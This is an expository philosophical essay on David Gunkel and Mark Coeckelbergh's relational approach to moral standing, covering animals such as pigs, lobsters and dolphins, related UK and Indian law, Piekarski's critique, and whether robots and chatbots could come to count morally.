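# David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh's relational approach to moral standing

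## Moral standing and the case against deciding it by properties

An entity has moral standing, or moral status, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Someone who smashes a neighbour's vase wrongs the neighbour but owes the vase nothing. Someone who kicks the neighbour's dog may also wrong the neighbour, but most people think the dog is owed something too. In philosophy, a moral agent is someone who acts and is responsible for the act, and a moral patient is anyone or anything to whom the agent owes something. A healthy adult is both, a newborn is only a patient, and people disagree about whether a lobster, a river or a robot is a patient.

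Most philosophers who ask whether an entity has moral standing decide by looking for a property, such as rationality or sentience (the capacity for feelings like pain and pleasure). David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh think relations come before properties. On their approach, an entity's standing arises in its relations with those who deal with it, and language, technology and place shape those relations.

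Gunkel works in the department of communication at Northern Illinois University. Coeckelbergh is a philosopher at the University of Vienna, and was at the University of Twente when they wrote their essay on animals. Each had published a book on moral standing in 2012, Gunkel's *The Machine Question* and Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations*.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel set out the approach for animals in *Facing Animals* (2014) and answered a critic, Michal Piekarski, in *Response to 'The Problem of the Question About Animal Ethics'* (2016). With Anne Gerdes, they edited *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), fifteen essays on the moral and legal status of social robots. They have also written two works on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The article *ChatGPT* (2023) criticizes the habit of sorting what such programs do into the real and the merely apparent, and *Communicative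 AI* (2025) is an introductory book. They restate the relational approach in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025), a chapter in a volume of relational sociology.

### The argument from properties

People eat pigs and share their homes with dogs, and the biology of the two animals does little to explain the difference. One response is to tell people to be consistent and stop eating whatever can feel pain. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel put off that judgment and ask how human beings come to ascribe standing in the first place. Before they can do so they have to dislodge the usual account, which the 2025 chapter by Gunkel and Coeckelbergh calls the properties approach and reduces, following Coeckelbergh's 2012 book, to three lines:

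1. Property P is enough for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

Line 1 is a moral claim and line 2 a factual one. For Peter Singer, the utilitarian whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, the property in both lines is the capacity to suffer. He starts from Jeremy Bentham's remark that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel report Singer as holding that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that this interest deserves consideration. A pig can suffer, so its interest deserves consideration.

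Tom Regan, who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), wanted rights for animals and based them on a richer property. He argued that every human being is a "subject-of-a-life", a being with wants, preferences, beliefs and feelings, whose welfare matters to it. Any subject-of-a-life has a claim to respect, and many animals are subjects-of-a-life, so they have that claim too. To support the claim that many animals are subjects-of-a-life, Regan offers the Cumulative Argument, which combines five considerations: common sense, the ordinary habit of saying that a dog is hungry, the weakness of the case for a sharp break between humans and other animals, the way animals behave, and the theory of evolution, which makes the difference one of degree. He does not think any of the five is enough alone.

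Regan's opponent here is René Descartes, who held that animals have no reason and compared them to clocks. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point out that Descartes and Regan nevertheless follow the same procedure, in which they find out what the animal is like inside and then decide how to treat it. They are right, but including an animal and excluding one require different premises. The three lines can only show that something has moral standing, and a pig that fails Regan's test might still pass Singer's. To show that something lacks moral standing, as Descartes tried to do, a philosopher needs the further premise that nothing without P has it. Several of the objections in *Facing Animals* apply mainly to that premise.

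### The human standard and the inherited line

The first objection concerns where the property comes from. On Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's reading, Singer begins with the human experience of suffering as an evil and asks which animals have something similar. Regan begins with human beings as subjects-of-a-life and asks which animals resemble them. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that both approaches are anthropocentric, because an animal counts to the extent that it resembles human beings. They distinguish this objection from Singer's point about speciesism, which is that like suffering deserves like treatment whatever the species. They don't dispute that conclusion, only how he reaches it. They add that relying on biologists who study animals doesn't solve the problem, because the philosopher still looks to their evidence for a likeness to human suffering.

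That complaint is weaker than it seems. Humans learned from their own case that pain is bad, but it does not follow that pain is bad because humans have it. Singer can say that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, and that humans are only the first known example. The complaint has more force for beings whose good, if they have one, is nothing like a human's, because a search for human-like pain would miss them.

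Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also question the division of labour in which philosophers establish that suffering matters and zoologists find out which creatures suffer. They argue that whoever decides which creatures suffer also decides which creatures belong to the moral community, and that this is a moral act even when it is presented as a neutral finding. They take from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida the idea that everything depends on the distinction between "who" and "what". In a footnote, they cite a question sent to the *Chicago Manual of Style* about whether a zombie takes "who" or "that". The editors answered that the writer gets to decide how much humanity to invest in the zombie.

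Line 1 certainly involves a moral decision, though Singer and Regan both make theirs openly and argue for it. Line 2 is harder to describe that way, because whether lobsters feel pain does not depend on what anyone decides about them, even if the answer has moral consequences. But investigators must still decide how much evidence to require. A strict test will exclude some creatures that suffer, while a lax one will burden people for the sake of creatures that feel nothing. Experiments cannot determine which mistake is worse, so the objection does hold for the choice of how strict to be.

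Most people never decide which beings have moral standing. They grow up in families that already eat meat or keep a cat, and they face the question later, if ever. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel stress that earlier generations drew such lines badly, at one time treating women, children and slaves as less than full persons and as expendable property. They quote the American conservationist Aldo Leopold on Odysseus, who came home and hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope because he suspected them of misbehaviour. The standards of his time allowed this because the girls were his property.

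The story is a good reason to distrust any boundary of moral standing that feels obvious, but a weaker reason to stop deciding moral standing by properties. The girls could suffer, and their lives mattered to them, whatever Odysseus and his neighbours thought. Singer and Regan can each cite those facts to explain what was wrong with the hanging.

### The lobster and the problem of other minds

One objection to line 2 is that suffering is an inner state, and nobody observes another creature's inner states directly. Researchers infer them from behaviour, nerves and brain scans. This is the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can tell that another being thinks and feels, and is not an automaton that merely behaves as if it did. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel bring up physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading inner capacities off faces and bodies, though they say that modern animal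 science has no such ambition. They also agree with the philosopher Steve Torrance that doubt about other minds comes in degrees, but they deny that any evidence could settle the question once and for all.

One could raise the same doubt about one's own sister, but in practice nobody does. The essay answers that people do have this doubt about some animals, such as the lobster. A lobster makes a sound as it cooks alive. Is the sound a sign of suffering or a reflex? If it is a reflex, may the cook ignore it? Would finding a nervous system help, and how complex would the system have to be? Coeckelbergh and Gunkel wrote in 2014 that scientists and philosophers could finish their work if the answers were clear.

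Appel and Elwood had already published a study of motivational trade-offs in hermit crabs in 2009. An animal makes such a trade-off when its response to something harmful depends on what else it stands to gain or lose, and a simple reflex would not vary in that way. *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2024), an article in a publication on animal welfare law, cites this study along with the finding that crayfish show anxiety-like behaviour, which human anti-anxiety drugs also modify. Neither result directly shows what a crustacean experiences, but both bear on the essay's question about reflexes and make the reflex explanation harder to defend.

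The larger step after 2014 was to judge such results together. Jonathan Birch and four colleagues did this for the London School of Economics in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), which drew on more than 300 scientific studies. Cephalopods are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and crayfish. Scientists had studied true crabs for years but had barely looked at shrimps. The reviewers advised the government against protecting only the well-studied species, because the gaps in the evidence partly reflected where scientists had chosen to look. Their advice rested on evidence about crabs, but it was also a judgment about which mistake to risk with shrimps. This supports part of what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say about the moral side of such findings.

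Ministers took the advice, and section 5 of the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 counts "any decapod crustacean" as an animal. A journal notice of the LSE *Review* quotes Lord Goldsmith, then the minister for animal welfare, as saying, "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". The Act mainly concerns government policy rather than how cooks treat animals. It created an Animal Sentience Committee to help Parliament hold ministers to account for how their policies affect animal welfare.

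Older rules on welfare at the time of killing govern what a cook may do. The Welsh version, which dates from 2014, the year of *Facing Animals*, already covers decapods and makes it an offence to kill them in ways that cause avoidable pain, distress or suffering. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation and its co-signatories have told the Welsh government that this already makes live boiling unlawful. Boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster, while splitting it lengthwise, done competently, takes no more than ten seconds, so the suffering is avoidable.

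In England, the government published an animal welfare strategy in December 2025. As quoted in the shellfish trade's statement (SAGB, 2026), the government intends to publish guidance on which killing methods satisfy the existing rules, and to state there that live boiling does not. Newspapers overstated this as a ban, as in The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*. The letter to the Welsh government, which the blog published in July 2026, still cites the guidance as a commitment.

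In an open letter dated 26 November 2026, reproduced in Veit's *Breaking News* (2026), 126 academics and professionals point out that neither the Animal Welfare Act 2006 nor the 1986 Act on animal experiments yet covers lobsters and crabs. Only the 1986 Act covers octopuses.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel were right that proof would not arrive for the lobster. The evidence was indirect, although Goldsmith, a politician, used the word "clear". But the law changed without proof, and it followed the properties approach, with sentience as the reason for protection and experiments as the ground for believing in it. The relational approach fits the gaps in the statutes better, as a description of how people grant moral standing. The same octopus has more protection in a laboratory than under the general welfare law, and nothing about its nervous system explains the difference. The signatories, who reason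 as Singer does here, call this an inconsistency and want it corrected.

### Acting on probabilities

A defender of properties can concede the problem of other minds and still argue from probability, just as a driver brakes for a shape in the road before knowing whether it is a child or a plastic bag. Jeff Sebo applies this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The Moral Circle* (2025). Gunkel and Coeckelbergh summarise him as arguing that AI could have moral status based on a capacity for sentience, or even a high probability of that capacity. Line 1 of the argument then becomes the claim that a high enough chance of P justifies some moral consideration. Line 2 becomes the claim that this chance exists, which evidence short of proof can support.

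Some think a chance well below "high" is enough. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024, which Veit quotes, requires only "a realistic possibility". Its signatories think insects meet that bar, and they call it irresponsible to ignore the possibility when a decision affects them. The stakes and the burden of taking precautions matter as well as the odds. If a lobster can be killed with a knife in ten seconds rather than boiled for several minutes, even a sceptic about lobster pain has little reason to insist on boiling it.

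*Facing Animals* is consistent with all this. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say there that people can only draw inferences and make partial judgments from evidence open to question, which fairly describes what estimating a probability requires. Their doubts about other minds count against demanding certainty, but Sebo does not demand it.

In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh treat Sebo's book as another example of the properties approach. They object that moral status is a recognition that society constructs, and that it emerges from the relationships in which an AI system operates rather than being inherent in the system because of its capabilities. This contradicts Sebo's conclusion without finding a fault in his reasoning about risk. Another argument in the chapter could support a sharper reply. Borrowing from Immanuel Kant, they write that people can never know what a thing is in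 itself, only how it appears to them. If so, nobody has ever been able to check an estimate of sentience against the fact, and one might wonder what a figure such as "one in ten" could mean. But the same reasoning makes it guesswork whether other people feel pain, and neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh treats it that way.

Sebo's argument therefore still stands as an answer to doubts about line 2. It cannot defend line 1, because a probability of sentience matters only if sentience does. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's deeper disagreement with him is about line 1, and to support their position they need a positive account of how a creature could come to count morally before anyone has settled what it feels.

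## How an animal comes to count: encounters, names and places

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel take the core of that account from Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995), a French philosopher born in Lithuania. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, he gave ethics the first place that philosophers had traditionally given to metaphysics or theology, and he worked by describing encounters between people. In his description, meeting another person makes someone responsible for that person before any reflection starts.

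Suppose a stranger collapses in the street. On the properties approach, a passer-by owes the stranger help because the stranger is human, or can suffer, and in theory the passer-by has to establish that first. Levinas reverses the order. The passer-by encounters the stranger's need as a demand and has to respond somehow, if only by hurrying on, before judging what sort of being made it. Levinas calls whoever makes the demand "the other", and he calls the way the other makes it the "face". He does not mean a physical feature. Larios (2020), in *Expressive Vulnerabilities*, quotes him as writing that "a hand or a curve of the shoulder" can express as the face does.

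The reversal also changes the problem of other minds. For Singer or Regan, the hidden inner life of an animal is an obstacle to deciding its moral standing. Levinas thinks that nobody ever fully knows another being, and that this is part of what makes it other. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel therefore treat the uncertainty as a condition of possibility for ethics, something that must be in place before anything can appear to us as having moral standing. A cook who hesitates over a lobster has already begun to respond to it, whatever zoologists eventually find out about its inner life.

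People do respond before they classify, but the claim that this response makes the stranger count goes further. A passer-by who stoops to help what turns out to be a shop dummy has also responded, and will feel foolish on discovering the mistake, but not guilty about walking away. Levinas can still be right about where the sense of obligation comes from, and at this stage Coeckelbergh and Gunkel use him mainly to explain that. They want to ask under what conditions a being comes to belong to the moral community, instead of what properties an animal has.

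### Levinas's dog and Derrida's cat

Levinas himself was thinking of human beings. Shaw points out in *Facing Nature*, a review of a collection of essays, that Levinas discussed the moral standing of animals in only two short pieces. One is about Bobby, a dog who adopted Levinas and his fellow prisoners in a prisoner-of-war camp in Nazi Germany. *Thinking Perhaps Begins There*, an essay on philosophers and animals, quotes his tribute to the dog, that "for him, there was no doubt that we were men". The other piece is a 1986 interview in which graduate students asked him about animals. He replied that one cannot entirely refuse a dog a face, but that people find the face first in human beings and only afterwards in animals. When asked about a snake, he said he didn't know whether it had a face.

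Derrida thought this hesitation contradicted Levinas's own principles, an objection Cervato (2024) sets out in *Without Asking*. For Levinas, the claim that others make on me does not depend on their resembling me, and it becomes more urgent the more radically they differ from me. An animal is surely more different from me than another human is, so by his own principles Levinas had less reason to hesitate over the snake than over a person.

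Coeckelbergh and Gunkel accept the objection but keep the principle. They add an argument from the philosopher Matthew Calarco. If ethics begins when something I could not have anticipated calls me into question, nobody can list in advance the beings that might do it. Calarco concludes that we must proceed from the possibility that "anything might take on a face", and must never rule it out.

This works well against a closed list, though it doesn't show that any particular animal has ever faced anyone. Larios also describes an obstacle within Levinas's philosophy. For Levinas, the other needs my help, but also judges me and asks me to justify what I do to everyone else. Perhaps only a being with responsibilities of its own can do that, in which case a pig would not qualify. Larios still wants to extend the face to other mortal beings, but also reports a more cautious solution by Diane Perpich.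 In her solution, animals enter ethics through politics, because other people can call me to account for how I treat the pig, whether or not the pig can.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point to Derrida's cat as an example of an encounter with an actual animal. In *The Animal That Therefore I Am (More to Follow)*, Derrida (2002) describes standing naked in front of her, feeling embarrassed, and then feeling ashamed of his embarrassment. He insists that she is a real little cat, not a symbol. His unease comes from finding himself looked at and doesn't depend on a theory of what cats understand about nudity. He thinks philosophers from Descartes to Levinas left this experience out of their theories when they wrote about animals.

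Coeckelbergh and Gunkel disagree with Derrida about suffering, though they don't say so. They set aside Bentham's question, "Can they suffer?", because they think it leads back to properties. In the same lecture, Derrida praises that question and writes that its form "changes everything". He argues that reasoning and talking are powers, whereas being able to suffer is a vulnerability that humans share with animals, and that nobody has ever seriously doubted that animals have it. He makes compassion for that suffering central to thinking about animals. His view seems closer to what happens when someone hears a pig scream. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could agree that suffering is often how an animal comes to face us and still deny that anyone has to verify it first, but that would bring them nearer to Singer than they want to be.

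Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also reject the question "Does the animal have a face?" The word "have" turns the face into one more property that an investigator could check for, like a nervous system, and they expect the answer to be no. They ask instead what it takes for an animal to appear as having a face. The distinction is sound, but they don't keep to it, since in the preceding paragraph they propose "Does this particular animal have a face?" as the question to ask in practice.

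### A pig at home and a pig in a barn

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel discuss three kinds of condition under which an animal gains or loses a face: personal relations, language, and place together with technology. For example, a family might take a piglet from a litter, name it Wilber (the name in *Facing Animals*) and raise it in the kitchen with the dog.

They follow Donna Haraway, an American scholar who has written at length about living with dogs, on personal relations. Haraway also drops Bentham's question, and asks whether animals can play or work. When a person and a dog play together, each learns to read the other's movements, and both change. "The partners do not pre-exist their relating", she writes. The piglet became the child's playmate only after the family fetched it, and the child then learned to tell a hungry grunt from a contented one. Haraway's sentence is still false of the piglet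 if taken literally, because the animal existed before they met.

For Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, giving the piglet a name makes it someone in particular, which calling it a pig does not. They treat naming as a performative utterance, a use of words that brings about a state of affairs instead of describing one, as a marriage vow does. They note that farming families often forbid children to name the animals intended for slaughter, and they claim that a pig called Wilber can no longer become meat. That claim is too strong, since plenty of smallholders name their animals and eat them anyway. The causation also runs in both directions. Parents who forbid the name have already decided to slaughter the pig, and the ban helps them go through with it.

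Coeckelbergh and Gunkel give the example of the Nazis, who replaced the names of Jewish prisoners in the concentration camps with numbers. This helped the Nazis run the camps, but it was also part of a process of dehumanization that made the killing possible.

People inherit some of the relevant language rather than choosing it. English speakers keep pigs and eat pork, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel suggest that the word "pork" may act as a moral shield because it doesn't remind the diner of the animal. They are right to be cautious. Germans call pork *Schweinefleisch*, which means "pig flesh", and English speakers use "chicken" for both the bird and its meat, yet neither word seems to put many people off eating the meat.

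Their better example is the word "animal". Derrida says humans gave themselves the right to apply it to other creatures. It covers both the oyster and the chimpanzee but usually excludes humans. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think that by separating humans from every other species, the word limits which answers seem possible when we ask how much a given creature counts, though it doesn't settle the question. Derrida invented a substitute, *animot*, which sounds like the French for "animals" and contains the French for "word". Coeckelbergh and Gunkel admit that they still write "animals" throughout, to conform to common usage.

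It also matters that Wilber is in the kitchen. The philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that pets belong to a house, though not in the way its roof does. People keep them in the house, where they "live" with us. Because Wilber is indoors, the family keeps running into him and he shares their meals and routines, whereas a pig in a distant shed would have fewer chances to interrupt them.

Suppose the family had never come and the same piglet had gone to an industrial barn. It would have no name, and the workers, whose job is to manage a building full of pigs, would call it livestock. It would be what Heidegger calls "standing reserve", stock held ready for use. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel allow that a worker may handle the pigs with care, but they don't regard careful handling as a personal relation, and how much care is possible depends on how the whole installation works. The missing name, the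 vocabulary of meat and the machinery all reinforce one another. The pig would have little chance of showing a face unless somebody named it or took it out.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel cite no studies of how farm workers see their animals, so this remains a plausible sketch. The piglet has the same nervous system in either place, and Singer would say that its suffering matters equally in both. Yet most people who hear his argument go on buying pork. The properties approach leaves this unexplained, but Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can explain it, because they think what people do depends less on their opinions about pigs than on the relations, words and buildings that shape how they meet pigs, or whether they meet them at all.

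### India's dolphins

The last case in *Facing Animals* is about dolphins. According to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, India had recently enacted a law declaring them "non-human persons" with rights to life and liberty. One could justify such a law with evidence from marine biology about dolphins' intelligence, their social life and the whistles they use as names. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel prefer to ask how dolphins came to appear as intelligent persons, over a long period in which scientists and others watched, dealt with and named them. They see the declaration as both a result of that history and a further step in it, because they think calling dolphins persons with rights changes how much dolphins count.

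India had not enacted such a law. *Policy on establishment of dolphinarium*, a circular dated 17 May 2013 from the Central Zoo Authority of the Ministry of Environment and Forests, sets out the ministry's decision not to allow dolphinariums and advises the states to reject any proposal for one. The ministry mentions personhood only among its reasons, reporting that "various scientists" have suggested seeing dolphins as "non-human persons" with rights of their own. It doesn't declare dolphins persons itself, and it never mentions a right to life or liberty.

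That wording comes from the news story that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel cite, Coelho's *Dolphin protection* (2013), published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Many other outlets made the same mistake, and Gizmodo tried to correct it in *No, India did not just grant dolphins the status of humans*. Then the environment minister made it too, stating in a written answer to the lower house of parliament on 9 December 2013 that India had granted dolphins "non-human personhood" status and was the first nation to do so (Lok Sabha, *Protection of Dolphins*, 2013). A minister's answer doesn't create a legal status, but it makes Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's error easier to forgive.

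The circular did have practical force. Under a 1972 Act, a dolphinarium counts as a zoo, and nobody may open a zoo without the Authority's approval. The development authority in Kochi told Coelho that it had withdrawn the licences for a planned dolphin park.

The example does not show a declaration changing an animal's standing, which is what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel most need it to show. The dolphins were protected by a rule about parks, and the ministry justified that rule by their intelligence and the distress that captivity causes them, both of which are properties. Bertoni and Beisel (2013), in *More-than-human intelligence*, also use Derrida and Haraway to read the decision but reach almost the opposite verdict. They welcome the protection but object that protecting dolphins for their intelligence merely extends the special place that humans claim for themselves to one more group. They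 would have liked the Authority to say more about the rivers and seas in which dolphins live, and about what removal from them does to the animals.

The historical part of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's reading holds up better. Campaigners introduced the idea of non-human persons during protests against dolphin parks, and officials put it into a circular as something scientists had suggested. A reporter described this as official recognition, and within seven months a minister told parliament that India had granted that recognition. People can quickly change how they talk about an animal, with or without a law.

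### What Coeckelbergh and Gunkel decline to claim

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel state that their analysis does not imply that people should treat farm animals more personally. They do not defend the view that relations with pets are the model for all good relations with animals, though they add that someone else could use the analysis to argue for it. Still, they are hardly neutral, since they speak of "defacing" animals and call for a transformation in how people think about and deal with animals.

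Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also doubt that people can bring about such a transformation at will. No individual chose the English language or designed the meat industry, so people have limited freedom to change them. They ask how a few enlightened people remaking everyone's relations with animals would differ from the usual paternalism, in which a privileged few decide for others' supposed benefit. They don't expect a final argument to settle the question. They recommend trying things out in ordinary life, and mention eating fish instead of mammals as one possibility people already explore.

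### Piekarski's objection and the reply

Michal Piekarski, the critic whom Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answered in 2016, accepted much of this. He agreed that philosophers should stop looking for properties and ask how a being becomes a moral subject, but complained that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel didn't stay with that question. In Kant's terms, it is a transcendental question, about what must be in place before anyone can even think of an animal as a moral subject. Piekarski thought they had slipped into the empirical question of whether a particular animal has a face, and had then recommended new habits and new technology without explaining how animals could belong to morality at all.

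Piekarski argued that they usually don't because human ethics has always been an ethics for beings that speak. If a dog met its owner at the door and asked what was for lunch, the owner's attitude to it would change at once. Since dogs will not do this, he proposed an "ethics of commitment" that doesn't depend on who or what the other is. Its motto is "I am committed to the Other because I am committed to myself", which means that I care for the pig because I want to be a better person.

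Coeckelbergh and Gunkel replied that they had always been asking the transcendental question of how an animal comes to appear as an other, not what faculties animals have. They argued that technology belongs in that inquiry because it shapes how people think and talk. They had used "language" to mean the power to name, which brings the dog closer and keeps the pig at a distance, rather than the ability to speak. They accused Piekarski of bringing properties back himself by treating speech as the essence of being human.

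A sociologist could study what a barn does to people's view of pigs, even though Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right that this is a different question from what pigs feel. In 2014 they themselves invited empirical studies of how animals gain and lose a face, so it is hard to accept their later description of the approach, in the reply, as "perhaps even non-empirical". Piekarski's complaint has some force here, because explaining what makes people respond to a pig does not yet show that they ought to.

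The reply is stronger on the ethics of commitment. If I treat the pig well to become a better person, I start from myself, and the pig is an opportunity for me to improve. Philosophers would say the pig then has indirect moral standing, meaning that people owe it good treatment for the sake of someone else or of their own character. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel borrow Levinas's phrase for such a view, "an ethics of the Same". In their own version, the other interrupts me, and I commit myself in response.

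Piekarski's view has one advantage when it comes to pigs kept in barns, which most people never meet. If responsibility begins when an animal interrupts us, it is unclear how anyone could be responsible for a pig they never encounter. Someone who wants to be decent, however, can give up pork without ever having met a pig. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel allow that a virtue ethics less concerned with self-improvement might fit with their approach, but they leave it for further discussion.

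## Where Gunkel and Coeckelbergh differ on robots and animals

Before they finished *Facing Animals*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh each reviewed the other's 2012 book for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. The reviews were friendly, but Coeckelbergh's made several serious complaints, most of them about machines. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's later work on robots shows that they did not settle all of these complaints.

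### The two books of 2012

Gunkel's *The Machine Question* begins by asking whether machines can be moral agents or moral patients, then challenges the question itself. Coeckelbergh's review, *David J. Gunkel* (2012), follows the argument through three chapters. In the first two, Gunkel examines the properties that philosophers have used to admit or exclude machines, such as consciousness, personhood and the capacity to suffer. He raises the problem of other minds against all of them. He also holds that drawing any line around the moral community does violence to those left outside. Descartes excluded animals by calling them machines, so Gunkel sees "machine" as a general name for whatever people have excluded from moral concern. In the third chapter, he turns to Levinas for an alternative, and takes Calarco's "anything might take on a face" to include machines. On this view, any moral guidelines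 people adopt are provisional. Gunkel does not want simply to add members to the moral community, and he also rejects the view that society constructs moral agents and patients, because it keeps the same two roles.

Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations* asks how people come to ascribe moral status. Gunkel (2013), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, describes the book's answer as relational, phenomenological and transcendental. It is relational because moral standing arises between entities rather than within one of them, and phenomenological because it concerns how an entity appears to people in social life. Coeckelbergh worried that philosophers could start looking up relations as they had once looked up properties, and so end up with a new theory of what moral reality is made of. He therefore made the inquiry transcendental, asking only about the conditions that make ascribing moral status possible.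 The second half of the book examines these conditions: language, social and cultural structures, bodies and materials, geography, and spiritual outlooks, whether religious or secular.

Gunkel called the book "a real game changer" and had one criticism, a "sin of omission". Coeckelbergh drew on thinkers from Diogenes to Bruno Latour but left out Levinas, although his claim that relations come before the things related is close to Levinas's claim that ethics comes before ontology, the study of what there is. Gunkel added that the book could also correct Levinas, because it allowed for animals and machines. The omission matters more than Gunkel's tone suggests. A list of conditions can explain why people treat a dog as someone and a pig as pork, but it doesn't include anything that makes a demand on them, as Levinas's other does.

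Coeckelbergh was more critical of Gunkel. Near the end of *The Machine Question*, Gunkel writes that "we, and we alone, are responsible for determining" how far moral responsibility extends. Coeckelbergh objected that this puts moral standing under human control, although standing grows out of linguistic, social and technological conditions that nobody fully controls. He also found the claim inconsistent, because Gunkel had criticised humans for appointing themselves the judges of who is a person.

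Gunkel could reply that people are often responsible for things they only partly control, as parents are for a child's manners. Coeckelbergh's metaphor of growth also obscures who is responsible, because nobody is to blame for how a hedge grows, whereas different people designed and paid for the industrial barn. He does say that the responsibility is "ours" as well as "mine", though he doubts how much control "we" have either.

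Coeckelbergh also objected that Gunkel's "face" is too abstract. Levinas wrote in response to his experience of the Second World War, but Coeckelbergh asked what experience Gunkel had in mind when he wrote about the face of a machine, and whether the machine was a computer, a present-day robot, or something out of science fiction. He wanted descriptions of people meeting machines, historical or imaginary, and found none. He also thought that Gunkel, like Levinas, reduced social life to an "I" facing a "you". In his view, a culture that classifies something as equipment may prevent its face from appearing to anyone, however open that person is.

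Coeckelbergh also criticized Gunkel for relying on the problem of other minds, which belongs to the Cartesian way of thinking Gunkel wanted to leave. He acknowledged in *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013) that the point came from Steve Torrance, who had made it about Coeckelbergh's own book at a conference in Birmingham.

### What the joint essay took from each

*Facing Animals* deals with most of these complaints. It combines Levinas, who was missing from Coeckelbergh's book, with Coeckelbergh's conditions, which take the essay beyond the "I" and the "you". It also uses Haraway's dogs as examples of the encounters that Coeckelbergh had found lacking in Gunkel's work.

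Coeckelbergh and Gunkel compromised on how far moral standing is a matter of decision. In their joint essay, they write that "we have to decide what kind of relation to animals we want", but soon afterwards warn against a "purely voluntarist, activist, and decisionist reading" of their advice, in which animals would count as soon as people decided that they did. They follow Gunkel's earlier work in telling readers to take responsibility for where they draw moral lines, and Coeckelbergh's in reminding them how little freedom they have to redraw them.

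The two halves don't fit together perfectly. In October 2013, three months before the essay appeared online, Coeckelbergh had argued against Gunkel that moral standing "can neither be declared nor decided". Yet according to the essay, declaring dolphins to be persons with rights changes their moral standing. Coeckelbergh has since moved towards the essay's position, and by 2023 he was arguing that people partly create moral status by declaring it.

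### Can a machine have a face?

Coeckelbergh also thought that Gunkel moved too easily from animals to machines. Most people have some experience of animals, but in 2012 few had any of intelligent robots. People who argue about animals also share an understanding that there might be a moral problem, which Coeckelbergh traced to their knowledge of real violence, "the violence that hurts". He therefore wanted Gunkel to say how a machine is vulnerable and what violence anyone could do to it. He argued that no machine will appear to people as having a face until they see such a vulnerability. He suspected Gunkel of assuming that machines will grow more intelligent until they join the moral community, as some animals have.

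The point about experience is weaker now that a great many people regularly talk with chatbots, but the point about vulnerability still holds, because a long conversation with a program doesn't show that anything could hurt it. Coeckelbergh also remarked that "the face may not end at the border of the machine". This applies even more to chatbots than to robots, since one program can hold thousands of conversations at once and it is unclear which of them, if any, would be the other.

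In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh discusses the kind of experience he had asked Gunkel to address. He describes people who play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and elderly people who look after Paro, a care robot in the form of a baby seal. They stroke the robot, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it, although they usually know that it is a machine. On the properties approach, this behaviour can only be a mistake. Coeckelbergh thinks that a robot can appear to us as a machine or in other ways, and that modern Western culture makes the other ways hard to take seriously. He asks for stories about particular people and particular robots that are as detailed as Haraway's stories about dogs.

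He accepts that relations with robots might be ethical relations of the kind Levinas described, but writes "Personally, I doubt it", based on the robots he knew and his guesses about later ones. He mentions the argument that machines cannot be true companions because they are not vulnerable as humans are. The word "companion" originally meant someone who shares one's bread. He still thinks there may be moral experiences somewhere between dealing with a "mere machine" and facing an other, but he says there are more urgent concerns, and gives animals as an example.

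For someone already attached to Paro, he suggests discussing the attachment rather than the robot's moral standing. This is sensible while the attachment lasts. But if the owner dies, her cat will still need someone to feed it and Paro won't, even if she felt similar affection for both.

In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), Coeckelbergh added evidence from psychology. Suzuki and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while showing them pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife about to cut a finger. They interpreted the responses to both as empathy, though stronger for the human hand. Kate Darling asked participants to strike hexbugs, small robots that look nothing like people. Participants hesitated significantly more if the robot came with a personal name or a lifelike backstory.

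Darling's result supports what *Facing Animals* says about naming a piglet, but it also shows why a name is not enough to establish moral standing. The name made people gentler towards a toy that, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing, so their gentleness does not by itself show that they owe it something. Coeckelbergh says that "descriptively" a robot's standing depends on how people talk about it and to it, whatever one thinks of how they should treat it. He calls a robot that appears to people in this way a "quasi-other", and says that the question of its status then becomes whether people should have social relations with it.

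### Protecting the robot for someone else's sake

Some viewers felt sorry for Spot, a robot dog, when Boston Dynamics showed its staff kicking it to demonstrate its balance. That reaction is hard to justify on utilitarian grounds, because a utilitarian finds no pain in the robot, or by traditional rules of duty, which concern human beings. Coeckelbergh thinks the strongest argument against mistreating robots probably comes from virtue ethics, which holds that someone who does it habitually develops a bad character. This argument doesn't require showing that people who kick robots go on to kick people, which would be difficult, as the long dispute about violent video games suggests.

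Two years earlier, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel had criticised Piekarski for an ethics in which people care about others to improve themselves. Coeckelbergh recognises that the argument from virtue has the same fault, because it is about the human, regardless of what happens to the robot. He calls the resulting moral standing "weak".

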